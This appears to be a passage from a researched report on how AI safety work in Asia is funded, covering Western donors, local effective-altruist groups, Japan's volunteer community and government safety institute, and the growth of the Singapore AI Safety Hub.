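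An applicant can guarantee an evaluation by the fund's recommenders only by winning a Speculation Grant, a fast award that any one of about forty people can approve from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Over 95 per cent of the applications that the fund evaluated in past rounds had one. These people largely decide which proposals the recommenders see, and an applicant from a city where none of the forty knows anyone has to rely on the written proposal.

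The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Asia very little. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recipients, and only one has a name that places it in Asia, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which received $336,000, about one per cent of the total. The announcement has no addresses, so organisations with neutral names could also be Asian, but it would take several of them to raise Asia's share much. The Oxford China Policy Lab, which works on China from Britain, received $719,000, more than twice as much as the Singapore hub. At the same share, Asia would receive a little over $600,000 in the 2026 round.

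According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money went to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. The fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* (2026), which explains two special sets of recommenders, ties freedom and fairness to humanity's survival and treats it as settled that leading experts consider AI an extinction risk. Even so, the fund recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, solely on the fairness recommenders' advice. A group in Asia that cared about bias and had no interest in extinction could in principle have won money the same way, though the fairness recommenders directed only $1.8 million of the $34.33 million.

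### Small grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund was a better fit for people working alone. Its parent, EA Funds, reports more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Until 2024 the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million. In 2025 it made 20 grants worth $1.2 million, and in August 2026 it closed.

The fund's lead, Caleb Parikh, explained the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He and the other managers had work they thought more valuable, and other funders had begun to make similar grants. Parikh also found that many of the grants he was keenest on carried the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main support organisation, which houses EA Funds. The difficult cases included grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy.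 Where a field has no organisations yet, funders can pay only individuals. Obstacles to funding them therefore probably do more harm in Jakarta than in Berkeley, where the same person could join an existing group's payroll or use its legal status.

Nothing replaced the fund straight away. BlueDot Impact, the course provider, made only 17 grants in 2025, worth $9,516 in total. By 1 November 2026, according to Manifund, it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, which is more grants than the Long-Term Future Fund made in nine years. Of these, 1,181 were Rapid Grants, which averaged about $3,000 and take about fifteen minutes to apply for. The other 95 went to people changing careers and averaged about $59,000. The totals are not broken down by country, so the funder that made the most small grants is also the hardest to trace by location. If one in twenty Rapid Grants went to Asia, that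 would be about 59 grants worth $175,000 in total, with several times as many recipients as Open Philanthropy's AI programme had there.

Applicants abroad now have some other sources of funding. Parikh and his colleagues planned to give about $2.8 million of their remaining $3.7 million to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new shared platform for donors that accepts individuals and organisations outside the United States. The other $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which takes applications at any time and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September 2026 with €50 million over three to seven years, also supports individuals and has no geographic focus. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organisation, which recommends funds to ordinary donors,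 will not rely on its evaluation of the old fund when it judges the Transformative AI Fund.

EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs. If that is right, the main harm from the 2025 funding shortage was that some groups in Asia and elsewhere never started, and nobody can count them.

### The local groups in 2023

*State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Cuevas, jiayang and colleagues, 2023), a survey written around a regional effective altruism conference in the Philippines in October 2023, gives the best picture of the groups themselves. Organisers from the region contributed the entries, so the detail is uneven, and some projects asked to be left out. The organisers chose what to report and had some reason to sound hopeful.

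The entries for the region mention four paid community organisers, two in Hong Kong and two in Japan. All four worked part-time and were paid by the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund. Singapore's group had recently gone from having a full-time employee to relying on volunteers. Open Philanthropy was paying for translation in Japan and South Korea. The entry for the Philippines does not mention salaries, but the country may well have had paid staff, since it had just hosted a three-day conference.

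| Country | Groups | Reported size | Reported funding | Interest in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | A national group and three university groups | Not given | None | One of six fields with local projects |
| Indonesia | A national group, begun in October 2022 | A little over 40 members | A group support grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism; no paid organisers | A quarter to a third of members |
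| Malaysia | A deliberately quiet national group and some rationalists | "Pretty small" | None | Not mentioned |
| Taiwan | A national group reviving in 2023 | Not given | None | A main interest of the newcomers |
| Vietnam | A national group, a university group and a LessWrong group | Not given | None | Not mentioned, but likely in the LessWrong group |

Indonesia's group reported the most about its own weaknesses. Someone had tried and failed to start a group two or three years earlier. Many members of the new group had already been looking for one, so their interest predated the support grant. The share of members interested in AI safety works out to about ten to fourteen people, in a country of more than 270 million. The group depended on one lead organiser, a foreigner who expected to leave within a year. It had only two student members and no university group, and most of the movement's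 books and websites were in English, which few Indonesians use. The grant probably paid for events that would have been harder to hold without it, but there is no sign that it persuaded anyone about AI.

Taiwan had an active community with regular reading groups in 2017. It faded as its leaders and some of its organisers left to study or work abroad. The organisers did not mention money when explaining the decline. Interest returned in 2023, especially in AI safety and in using data to make decisions. Several Taiwanese then went to the conference in the Philippines and came back with plans for student groups, new reading groups and translations into Chinese. The organisers thought Taiwan had a special role in reaching Chinese speakers because the government in Beijing was wary of the movement. Interest in Taiwan had therefore revived before a funded conference turned it into plans.

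In Vietnam it is clearer that local interest in effective altruism came before Open Philanthropy's grant for translation into Vietnamese. By November 2023 the country already had a group that, according to its organisers, had restarted many times and that people knew mostly through debate competitions, online content and a Vietnamese translation of *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism. A small LessWrong group was also growing. The later grant may have brought in new readers.

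Malaysia's organisers preferred to stay quiet, partly for lack of time. They noted that some Malaysians worked for effective altruist organisations in Britain and the United States, so part of Malaysia's contribution to the movement was made abroad. Groups in the Philippines, by contrast, could point to projects in AI safety, biosecurity, farm animal welfare, mental health, global health and operations, as well as a 2021 list of recommended local charities. A student who joined one of the country's university groups would have met the extinction argument as one topic among several.

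None of these groups appears to have come out of a funded campaign. Their members had found the ideas through books, the internet or time abroad, and most of the groups had too little money to employ anyone. The movement's donors may have helped to produce the material those members read, but the survey is evidence against the idea that local grants created the interest, at least in Indonesia, Taiwan and Vietnam.

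### After FTX

The survey appeared a year after FTX collapsed in November 2022. For some months after the collapse, other funders also became slower and more cautious, and experimental projects in countries without an existing field were easy to put off. Organisers in poorer countries were often less able to wait because many helped pay their families' bills, and some had moved on by the time a grant came through. The scandal also made the subject somewhat less respectable. There are anecdotes from India, Brazil and Mexico of professors warning students that work on AI safety was unserious and resembled a doomsday cult.

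Small grants stayed uncertain well into 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund was unsure of its own income and put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40 per cent of the grants that had met its funding threshold. A commenter on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* complained of having applied at the end of April and heard nothing after four months and two emails. In November the organisers in Japan still listed the funding situation after FTX among their difficulties.

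Tallinn's funding through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, rose from $10 million in the round for the second half of 2022 to $21 million in the round for the first half of 2023, about twice what the fund had estimated. Most of its recipients are existing organisations, so the increase would have helped laboratories in California more than volunteers in Hanoi.

Interest in Asia did not shrink when budgets did. The Indonesian group held its first event in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, and had about forty members a year later. Taiwan's newcomers arrived in 2023. If grants had been producing the interest, it should have weakened when they became scarce. But ChatGPT had just come out, and after the pause letter of March 2023 it was much easier to talk about extreme risks from AI without seeming odd, even where no local field existed. These events explain the groups' growth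 at least as well as long-held local conviction does, and grants explain it poorly.

### Astralis, and donors from outside the movement

No group in the 2023 survey named the Astralis Foundation as a funder. Three years later, it may have become the largest source of AI safety money aimed at Asia. Astralis says none of its donors dominates, and it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. The complaint that one fortune shapes the whole field therefore applies less to Astralis than to Coefficient Giving.

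Astralis publishes no totals on its own site, but according to an August 2026 job posting cited by Manifund, it had raised and spent more than $30 million on more than 15 grantees in its first eighteen months. It had "mobilized" over $60 million so far in 2026, planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year, and hoped to make $100 million in grants in 2027. The mobilized money may include pledges that Astralis has not yet paid out.

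The foundation's stated purpose in Asia is to build AI safety capacity and international cooperation. None of the other funders described so far has a regional goal of this kind. The foundation had completed its first eighteen months by August 2026, so it started no later than early 2025. It may have focused on Asia from the start or only later. The Asia programme probably began after AI safety had gained small followings in Indonesia and Taiwan.

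One of the three grantees that Manifund names, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, is in Asia, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports it. The others are the European Union team of the Institute for Law & AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva. If only a tenth of the $60 million went to Asia, that would be $6 million, about twelve times the estimated total that Open Philanthropy's AI programme gave to recipients there. That could be enough to turn a few reading groups into institutions with staff.

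There are also few people choosing Asian grantees. Lowe Lundin, who now runs the Transformative AI Fund, previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis and co-founded Impact Academy, a training organisation since renamed SteadRise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid its grant for the Singapore hub to Impact Academy Limited. Such overlaps are common in a small field and can be useful, because funders need people who know the applicants. But these three funders may rely on much the same contacts, which would give applicants unknown to those contacts fewer chances than the number of funders suggests.

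Some donors came from outside the effective altruist movement. One is Luminate, a philanthropy that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. Its grant record, *DotAsia Foundation*, lists $110,000 for AI Safety Asia over twelve months in 2025, paid through that foundation. This was about a third of what the Singapore hub received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Luminate files the grant under "Information Ecosystems", which suggests concern with the media and online debate and is closer to the responsible-AI framing than to fear of extinction. The category is weak evidence of what AI Safety Asia believes, since an organisation worried about extinction could also run a project on misinformation. But the grant does show that a group with "AI safety" in its name could win funding in Asia from a donor with no particular interest in extinction.

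That use of the word matches how people talk about AI in much of the region. AI Safety Hong Kong, a group seeking small donations on Manifund, told potential donors that the little local discussion of risk centred on bias, privacy and transparency. Other donors outside the movement do take the larger danger seriously. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for dialogues on AI risks among leading scientists from around the world. Open Philanthropy had supported the same organisation, so donors inside and outside the movement sometimes pay for the same work.

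Governments also fund AI safety research. The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, funds research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that its first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, with money from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, among others. Britain's deputy prime minister announced the awards at the AI Impact Summit in India (Granted, 2026). Neither the summit's location nor the number of countries shows that a laboratory in Asia won an award, since the eight could be Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and four European countries.

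## Japan: a volunteer community with almost no grants

Effective-altruist money reached Japan earlier than most of Asia, through grants for part-time organisers and translators at EA Japan, the movement's national group. The people who started Japan's AI safety groups were mostly unpaid. Japan is therefore a good place to see how far concern about AI spreads with very little grant money.

### From a reading group to an international conference

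People interested in AI safety have met in Japan since 2018, but regularly only since Blaine Rogers founded AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023, according to Esa Koskinen's *Case for Funding AI Safety in Japan* (2026). Rogers, a machine-learning engineer who spoke Japanese and had worked for a European self-driving car company, believed after "some light research" that he was the only person in the country inclined to work on the subject. He paid for the group himself because visa problems, which he later solved, kept him from looking for funding.

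The group's main activity was a weekly *benkyōkai*, or study session. AI Safety Tokyo held 47 of them in its first year, each with 4 to 13 people and an average of 7. A total of 52 people came, 31 of them more than once. They included staff from Google, Amazon and Rakuten, and academics from the University of Tokyo and RIKEN, a national research institute. Four guests, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave lectures. Rogers counted at least four mid-career academics and professionals who became highly engaged effective altruists because of the group, which none of the movement's donors funded.

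Rogers then tried to get some of his money back. He offered the year's work on Manifund as an impact certificate, which lets a donor pay for a good result after it has been achieved. As a guide to the price, he cited the $60,000 to $95,000 a year that Open Philanthropy was offering some university group organisers. No one bid on the certificate.

Other AI safety events soon followed the founding of AI Safety Tokyo. In March 2023 Conjecture, a London AI company that works on safety, and Araya, a Tokyo company run by the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, organised the Japan Alignment Conference, on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. In July Simon MacGregor and others ran a session on alignment at a conference on artificial life. Rogers attributed much of this growth to large language models, which had made safety a worldwide priority that year. ChatGPT had come out two months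 before he started his group, so the common-cause account explains the timing of Japan's growth better than any grant does.

EA Japan was the only part of this scene with paid staff. Cuevas and colleagues estimated that it had about seven active core members in November 2023. That year it held a student conference for about 30 people and ran an introductory course on effective altruism and a study group on AGI, both in Japanese. It also published the movement's whole handbook in Japanese on a new website. One of its two paid organisers, Masayuki Nagai, hosted an online study group on alignment. So grants helped bring the argument about AI into Japanese, though for a small audience. EA Japan was also helping to set up a separate organisation to build the AI safety field in Japan.

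That organisation was probably the AI Alignment Network, known as ALIGN, a non-profit that grew out of the Japan Alignment Conference. Kanai co-founded it, and Koichi Takahashi, who works on AI for science at RIKEN and Keio University, chairs it. By June 2024 it had about 100 active members in its online workspace, study groups on several technical subjects, and a contest for scenarios of a future with superintelligence, run with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024), the slides from a talk Takahashi gave that June, dates ALIGN's establishment to September 2024, perhaps because the network planned its formal launch for then. Takahashi also announced the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese, although EA Japan had already run its study group on much the same subject.

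In its first year, AI Safety Tokyo described ALIGN as a "Japan-native funding organization". Koskinen's 2026 list shows ALIGN with six board members and almost no budget, so any grant money it may have had did not last long.

AI Safety Tokyo's most ambitious project was the Technical AI Safety conference, which it held in Tokyo in 2024 and 2025 with Noeon Research, an AI company where Rogers worked. At the conference, researchers from the University of Tokyo, RIKEN and the government's new AI safety institute met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Oxford and Cambridge. The study sessions grew less. In an update from its third year, AI Safety Tokyo reported 54 new participants since the first year, bringing the number of people who had taken part in at least two hours of discussion to about 100. It had 13 regular members, and average attendance was still 7. Another 31 people attended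 its 14 seminars on generative AI for business people, which had less technical safety content.

Rogers moved back to Britain in late 2024, but the group kept holding monthly seminars. If it had depended on Rogers's savings and enthusiasm, it might well have closed then. Its survival suggests that some members had their own interest in the subject, as one would expect if concern did not depend on money.

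The conference was harder to keep in Tokyo. AI Safety Tokyo looked for sponsors for a third one, but in 2026 Noeon Research held it in Oxford with the university's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Koskinen blames the move on Tokyo's lack of a "funded ecosystem". The group had said a year earlier that it lacked people with time and energy more than it lacked money, though it added that money could buy some of that time. The move may also have happened because Noeon had worked on all three conferences and Rogers, its link to the Tokyo group, was living in Britain by then.

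### What Koskinen counted

Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, spent about 120 hours on the finances and grant applications of AI safety organisations and independent researchers in Japan for the estimates he published in August 2026. Several people who knew different parts of the community helped refine his public spreadsheet. He acknowledges that his own group would benefit if donors believed him, so his figures for what each group has now are more reliable than his figures for what it could do with more money.

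| Group | People | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none | Technical safety research |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none | Technical research and governance |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none | Seminars, governance work and conferences |
| AI Alignment Network | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly panel talks for researchers |
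| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee | Public awareness and debate about extinction risk |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | About half a full-time post | A technical training course |
| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none | Student groups, hackathons, translation and events |

The groups in the table total just over 100 people, though some may belong to more than one group. Koskinen puts paid work among them at 2.5 full-time posts. That may be too high, since AGI Hub's employee earns $15,000 a year, less than half the $40,000 that Koskinen gives as the average salary for a mid-career researcher in Japan. The community still held about 80 events in the year before he wrote.

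He estimates that another $2.1 million would raise the number of paid posts to 44 in 2027. That is about $51,000 for each new post. He puts the cost of employing a mid-career researcher at $60,000, including taxes and insurance, so the plan must rely on cheaper staff, posts that start partway through the year, or both. The $2.1 million leaves nothing for offices or events. He thinks $426,000 would clear the worst bottlenecks but achieve less per dollar.

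Koskinen argues to donors that Japan is cheap. He compares his $60,000 with a cost of $105,000 to $140,000 for an entry-level research job in the United States, which makes an American researcher 1.8 to 2.3 times as expensive. But he uses an average Japanese salary, and an English-speaking researcher whom a large technology company would also like to hire may expect more.

He knows of about a dozen people who came to Japan, did independent safety research for around six months, could not get funding and left the field. He has spoken to roughly a third of the community, so he thinks the true number is two to four times as high. Some had already been through MATS, which Open Philanthropy backed, or similar courses. If he is right, foreign donors have paid to train people who then left the field because they could not get a much smaller sum to continue.

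### Why the applications failed

People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded. He asked why applications failed or why people never submitted them, and lists five answers, starting with the most prominent.

People most often said that applying takes too long. Koskinen estimates that getting one grant from a Western source can take 50 to 200 hours. Funders have tried to make the first step easier. In its $40 million call for technical research, Open Philanthropy asked for short expressions of interest and encouraged people to send one even if they were unsure that their project fitted. But a short first form does not shorten the full application or the wait. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* promised most decisions within eight weeks, which the funder extended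 to three months after it was renamed Coefficient Giving. Small grants, such as BlueDot's Rapid Grants, are quicker to get, which would fit a year in which only money for venues came through.

The next answer was that the odds seemed too poor, as people expected to make ten or more applications just to find out whether anyone was interested. Koskinen's record partly supports this. If each application had a one in four chance of winning a substantial grant, 20 failures in a row would be extremely unlikely. At one in ten, a run of 20 to 25 failures would happen roughly one time in ten, so the record does not rule out modest odds. He does not say which funders he applied to or how good the applications were.

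AI Safety Tokyo's experience shows that encouragement from a funder may not bring money. Open Philanthropy's call for field-building projects gave the group as its example of a local meetup, and Coefficient Giving has kept the example. The group's third-year update mentioned this and said that Open Philanthropy had never funded it, but did not say whether it had ever applied. Rogers had not sought funding in the first year.

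Many people also did not know where to apply. Koskinen reports that many have heard only of Coefficient Giving and the now-closed Long-Term Future Fund, and that some Japanese researchers don't know that foreign funding exists. Nothing the funders say contradicts this. Their calls are open to applicants worldwide, but they announce them in English, often on forums that few Japanese academics read.

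Another answer was that some applicants' plans were not clear enough. Koskinen thinks this can be true of volunteers who want to go full-time but still have many things to work out. This answer matches the preference for established institutions and proven researchers in Coefficient Giving's governance call. A volunteer in Tokyo who has never had a paid job in the field will struggle to show the track record needed to get one.

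Finally, some people cannot lawfully or practically receive foreign grants because of their visa, tax position or bank. Open Philanthropy opened its governance call to anyone, including people working independently, but that does not help someone whose visa forbids the work. Rogers's first year shows that the problem is real, but it does not affect everyone, because EA Japan's organisers and translators did receive foreign grants. It probably affects foreigners living in Japan most, and they make up a good part of the community.

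Koskinen proposes a Japanese non-profit that would apply to foreign funders on everyone's behalf and pass the money on. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications, but if they each apply once to the non-profit and it applies to the five funders, the total is 25. Volunteers have started the paperwork. The arrangement would help with time, unfamiliarity and legal status, and a little with unclear plans, since local reviewers could give advice. It would not make the funders more interested in Japan. It would also concentrate decisions in a small circle of people who would know most of the applicants and might belong to the same groups.

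### The government's $56 million

One organisation in Japan's AI safety community, the Japan AI Safety Institute, has plenty of money. The government set it up in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry, METI. The institute's introduction, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), traces it to the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries worked on rules for generative AI from May 2023. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Cabinet Office's draft plan to strengthen the institute, gives more weight to the British summit of November 2023, after which Britain and the United States founded their own institutes and Prime Minister Kishida ordered a Japanese one. Both accounts describe governments responding to one another, and neither mentions a foundation.

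Koskinen gives the institute's budget as $56 million, which roughly matches the Cabinet Office's figure of ¥8.8 billion. The money comes from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 and is not regular yearly income. The previous year's supplementary budget provided only ¥380 million, and in April 2026 officials were still discussing how to give the institute stable funding. The institute had 31 staff, including people who also worked elsewhere, compared with more than 200 in Britain.

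Filling Koskinen's $2.1 million gap would take less than 4 per cent of the ¥8.8 billion, but none of it reaches the volunteer groups, mainly because of how the money is distributed. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) describes the route for part of it. The Cabinet Office transfers funds to METI, which passes them to IPA as an operating grant. IPA then contracts companies to produce a guide to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), a tool for checking their risks, three datasets and a program for evaluating AI models. Reading groups don't produce the kind of work these contracts pay for. Another part of the budget pays a national industrial research institute to study the safety of robots that work alongside people.

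The institute has no grant programme, according to Koskinen, and its reporting rules make small payments expensive to administer. It also has few staff. The supplementary budget amounts to about ¥280 million ($1.8 million) for each of them, which is a strong reason to sign a few large contracts. In its draft plan, the Cabinet Office admitted that the institute could not yet build evaluation tools by itself, and blamed a shortage of staff and money. The institute had published a dataset from a national research institute and a tool that it had paid companies, including the electronics firm NEC, to develop. Koskinen adds that many of the institute's leaders also hold executive jobs in large companies. The director, Akiko Murakami, is chief data officer of the insurance group SOMPO Holdings. Koskinen and others have tried to win the institute's support, so far without success, and the two sides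 mostly just run events together.

The institute could have a different policy. The same Cabinet Office document describes Britain's Alignment Project as a fund of about ¥3 billion, so Japanese officials knew of a government institute that made grants for this kind of research. Their plan includes no equivalent fund. It proposes building up a community of researchers with the institute's existing partners, which are all national research bodies. These include RIKEN, where Takahashi works, but not the network he chairs.

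The institute's purpose also differs from that of the volunteers. The plan's stated aim is to provide trustworthy AI and make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use it. METI hopes that the new guides and tools will lead companies to invest more. Anthropic's chief executive visited Prime Minister Takaichi in October 2025, on the day his company signed a cooperation agreement with the institute. She thanked him for working with it and said she hoped for further investment in Japan. According to AISI Japan's *活動(International)*, OpenAI signed a similar agreement in May 2026. These companies have closer contact with the institute than any philanthropy has.

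The government does pay some attention to extreme dangers. The plan's missions include preventing events that threaten national security or people's lives, and its schedule has the institute testing whether AI can help to make chemical or biological weapons, listed in the same line as deepfakes and copyright infringement. Human extinction is not among the missions. In December 2025, Takaichi cited growing anxiety about AI safety and ordered an expansion towards a staff of 200. When the cabinet revised its national AI plan in July 2026, it again called for a much stronger institute, because more capable models had increased the danger of cyber attacks. The revision came early, after rapid advances such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. Official concern in Japan has grown with the technology and with the actions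 of other governments, and has not depended on the volunteers or on grants to them.

### Who spoke of extinction without a grant

Japan had a long debate about AI before any of these groups existed. Academics began holding meetings on AI and society around 2015, and in 2017 the communications ministry published draft guidelines for AI research, to which Takahashi contributed as an expert. He says the discussion focused on immediate risks such as bias, copyright, privacy and false information. In 2024 he said that long-term risks received relatively little attention and that Japan had a minor presence in alignment research, which he called a missed opportunity.

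Takahashi is also the clearest example of a Japanese scientist who took up the subject without the funders' help. He published a paper on scenarios for the future of machine intelligence in 2018, five years before Rogers concluded that nobody in Japan was working on AI safety. He works for a state research institute and a large private university. The paper conflicts with the money-first account, since none of Open Philanthropy's known grants in Japan paid for AI research.

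ALIGN's other directors include Hiroshi Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo who has tried to explain why so few people in Japan share the concern. In a post on LessWrong, Yamakawa points to a culture that expects to live happily with machines, which he links to polytheism and to cartoons with friendly robots. He also cites *sontaku*, the habit of guessing what one's superiors want and not contradicting it, and a preference for discussing concrete situations over abstract ones. Koskinen agrees that Japan is optimistic about technology but also sees a culture that values caution, and thinks a fairly small effort could shift the balance towards caution. Neither offers data for these generalisations. If Yamakawa is right, a large grant to raise awareness in Tokyo might change fewer minds than the same grant in London.

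Some of the people who talked about extinction risk had no academic post. A writer known online as bioshok3 has a following on Twitter and has spoken in Japanese about alignment at an AGI research group and other events. Shoka Kadoi, who took part in LessWrong through machine translation, attended the symposium celebrating ALIGN's establishment. Kadoi called the spread of Japanese AI safety organisations good news for "humanity's survival". AGI Hub is the only group on Koskinen's list whose stated work includes public debate about extinction, and one of only two, apart from the government's institute, with any paid staff. Koskinen does not identify the source of its $1,250 a month. If it is a foreign donor, that is a small piece of evidence for the money-first account.

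These voices have had little reach. Koskinen writes that extinction risk from AI is almost unheard of among Japanese politicians and the general public. He attributes this partly to a lack of material in Japanese for decision-makers who want to learn. Open Philanthropy had begun paying for translation years earlier, but the effective-altruist texts it paid for would be of little use to a member of parliament who wants advice on AI law.

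### Imported arguments and a Japanese answer

Many of the ideas came from abroad even where no grant was involved. In 2024 Takahashi explained catastrophic risks to his audience using a list from the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. The center's founder, Dan Hendrycks, was an external adviser to ALIGN. AI Safety Tokyo devoted sessions to *AI 2027*, an American scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, and to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper which argues that people could lose control of society to AI step by step, even if no machine is malicious.

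Foreign speakers also addressed Japanese audiences. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, visited Tokyo for the Technical AI Safety conference and later gave ALIGN a talk on how to build the field. Sixty-six people signed up for *ALIGN Webinar #11 with David Dalrymple (davidad)*. Dalrymple headed a government safety programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but Kidd's programme had grown with Open Philanthropy's help. Foreign philanthropy therefore reached Japanese listeners indirectly, through people whose careers it had supported elsewhere, and a count of grants to Japan would miss this.

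Japanese researchers added ideas of their own. Takahashi argued in 2024 that alignment should cover more than making a system obey its developer, and should include the conditions for a harmonious society of humans, today's AI and future AGI. Yamakawa had proposed research on "post-singularity symbiosis", or how people might live alongside machines that have surpassed them. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (June 2025) starts from the same premise as much Western writing on extinction, that humanity may not be able to keep advanced AI under control. The Western pause letter had asked developers to stop because of similar fears. The manifesto instead expresses the hope that humans and AIs will protect each other's well-being and so avoid catastrophe. Its author founded the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter within ALIGN in January 2026 to continue the work, and the chapter accepts donations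 through the network.

Projects about living with AI can raise some money in Japan. Shosuke Nishimoto and Ryota Takatsuki, doctoral students at the University of Tokyo and the University of Sussex, asked the public to support research into how AI sees the world, so that people and AI can live together. They raised ¥1,928,900 (about $12,000) from 238 supporters, against a goal of ¥1 million. In June 2026 the project also won an award from the Nippon Foundation, one of Japan's largest philanthropies. Because the appeal was for coexistence, its success is little evidence of whether the same donors would pay for research on extinction.

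## Singapore: a government agenda joined by foreign donors

In Japan, the government's safety institute and the volunteer groups have little to do with each other beyond shared events. Their counterparts in Singapore work together more closely, although the local movement was no stronger at the start. In November 2023 EA Singapore had just gone from having a full-time organiser to relying on volunteers. According to Cuevas and colleagues, it held one social a month and otherwise consisted mostly of a WhatsApp group. The National University of Singapore (NUS) also had a group. There was an AI safety interest group, with no staff or project listed. The organisations with a definite programme mostly worked on food and farm animals. One ran courses on animal welfare, another advised companies on cage-free eggs, and a third promoted alternatives to meat.

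In an online discussion well before 2025, some effective altruists abroad considered whether Singapore should become Asia's centre for reducing AI risk. It was English-speaking, Beijing and Washington both respected its government, and other countries had copied its policies. If its leaders became convinced, they could say publicly that the danger was real and sponsor treaties about it. Supporters of the idea argued that Singaporeans who already worried about AI had mostly left for London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and would come home if there were something to join. So some members of the movement hoped to persuade the Singaporean state, as the money-first account would predict.

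### The Singapore AI Safety Hub

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) opened in early 2025 as a shared office and events space at 22 Cross Street, in the city centre. It advertised short talks by existing members for its launch party, which drew 112 people. The speakers worked for FAR.AI, Truthful AI and Apart Research, which do technical research, and for The Future Society, which works on AI governance. Most of these employers had their headquarters abroad, so people with jobs in AI safety were living in Singapore before the hub opened.

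Later events drew fewer people. BlueDot Impact, the course provider, held its first community event in the city together with the hub, and 91 people came. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore* invited alumni of its courses first, so foreign-funded teaching had already reached people in Singapore. An introductory evening for people with no technical background had 67 sign-ups. Turnout and sign-ups for these one-off events are weaker evidence of commitment than the weekly attendance of about seven people at AI Safety Tokyo's study sessions.

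The hub's first known grant was a $30,000 Speculation Grant, a fast award that one person can approve. The hub won it before the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round ended, and it was part of the $336,000 that the fund recommended in 2025. Another $36,000 was a matching pledge, which Jaan Tallinn pays only if other donors give as well. The fund's main group of recommenders accounted for $192,000 of the $336,000. Its named members included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who are among the people most worried about extinction. Both are from MIRI, the institute that had turned to extinction risk in 2005. The fairness recommenders, whom the fund had chosen for their interest in fairness, added $29,000. The fund's software calculated the remaining $116,000 from an average of all the recommenders' judgments. The freedom recommenders gave nothing.

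Impact Academy Limited received the money on the hub's behalf, probably because the hub was not yet a company and would have needed a fiscal sponsor. The hub was incorporated only on 29 December 2025, according to Scam.SG (2026), a site that republishes company-register data. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) told other donors where more money could go. Impact Academy would have received another $70,000 if the round had been $5 million larger, and $170,000 if it had been $15 million larger. These sums were almost certainly meant for the hub, the only project under Impact Academy's name in the main round.

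SASH's *Head of Operations* (2026), a job advertisement from September 2026, reports that the hub had grown from the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in December 2025 to 10, and expected to reach 20 within a few months. A year earlier it had been looking for a director at S$120,000 to S$150,000 (about US$93,000 to US$117,000), and it now expected to pay its head of operations US$125,000 to US$175,000. If each cost US$100,000 a year, ten staff would cost US$1 million a year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant would have paid them for about four months. Someone else must be paying for much of the growth. The most likely source is the Astralis Foundation, which names the hub as a grantee but doesn't publish the size of its grants.

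In its first year the hub had a room, events and roughly one paid person, much like the volunteer groups in Tokyo. Larger grants clearly made a difference, allowing it to hire more staff and plan a permanent Singapore office for up to 40 people. Donors cannot have caused the interest of those who came to the launch party, though some of these guests already worked for organisations that the same donors supported.

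The hub has also become less Singaporean as it has grown. The advertisement describes it changing from a local community group into an international research organisation, and SASH was registering a British charity called Seabridge AI. Its founder and managing director, Miro Plueckebaum, lives mainly in London. He spent six years in China and Singapore, partly at the technology company ByteDance. He later worked on engagement with China at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and at GovAI, a research centre that Open Philanthropy has funded. His co-leader, Vivian Leung, spent 12 years in the United Nations system and lives in Singapore.

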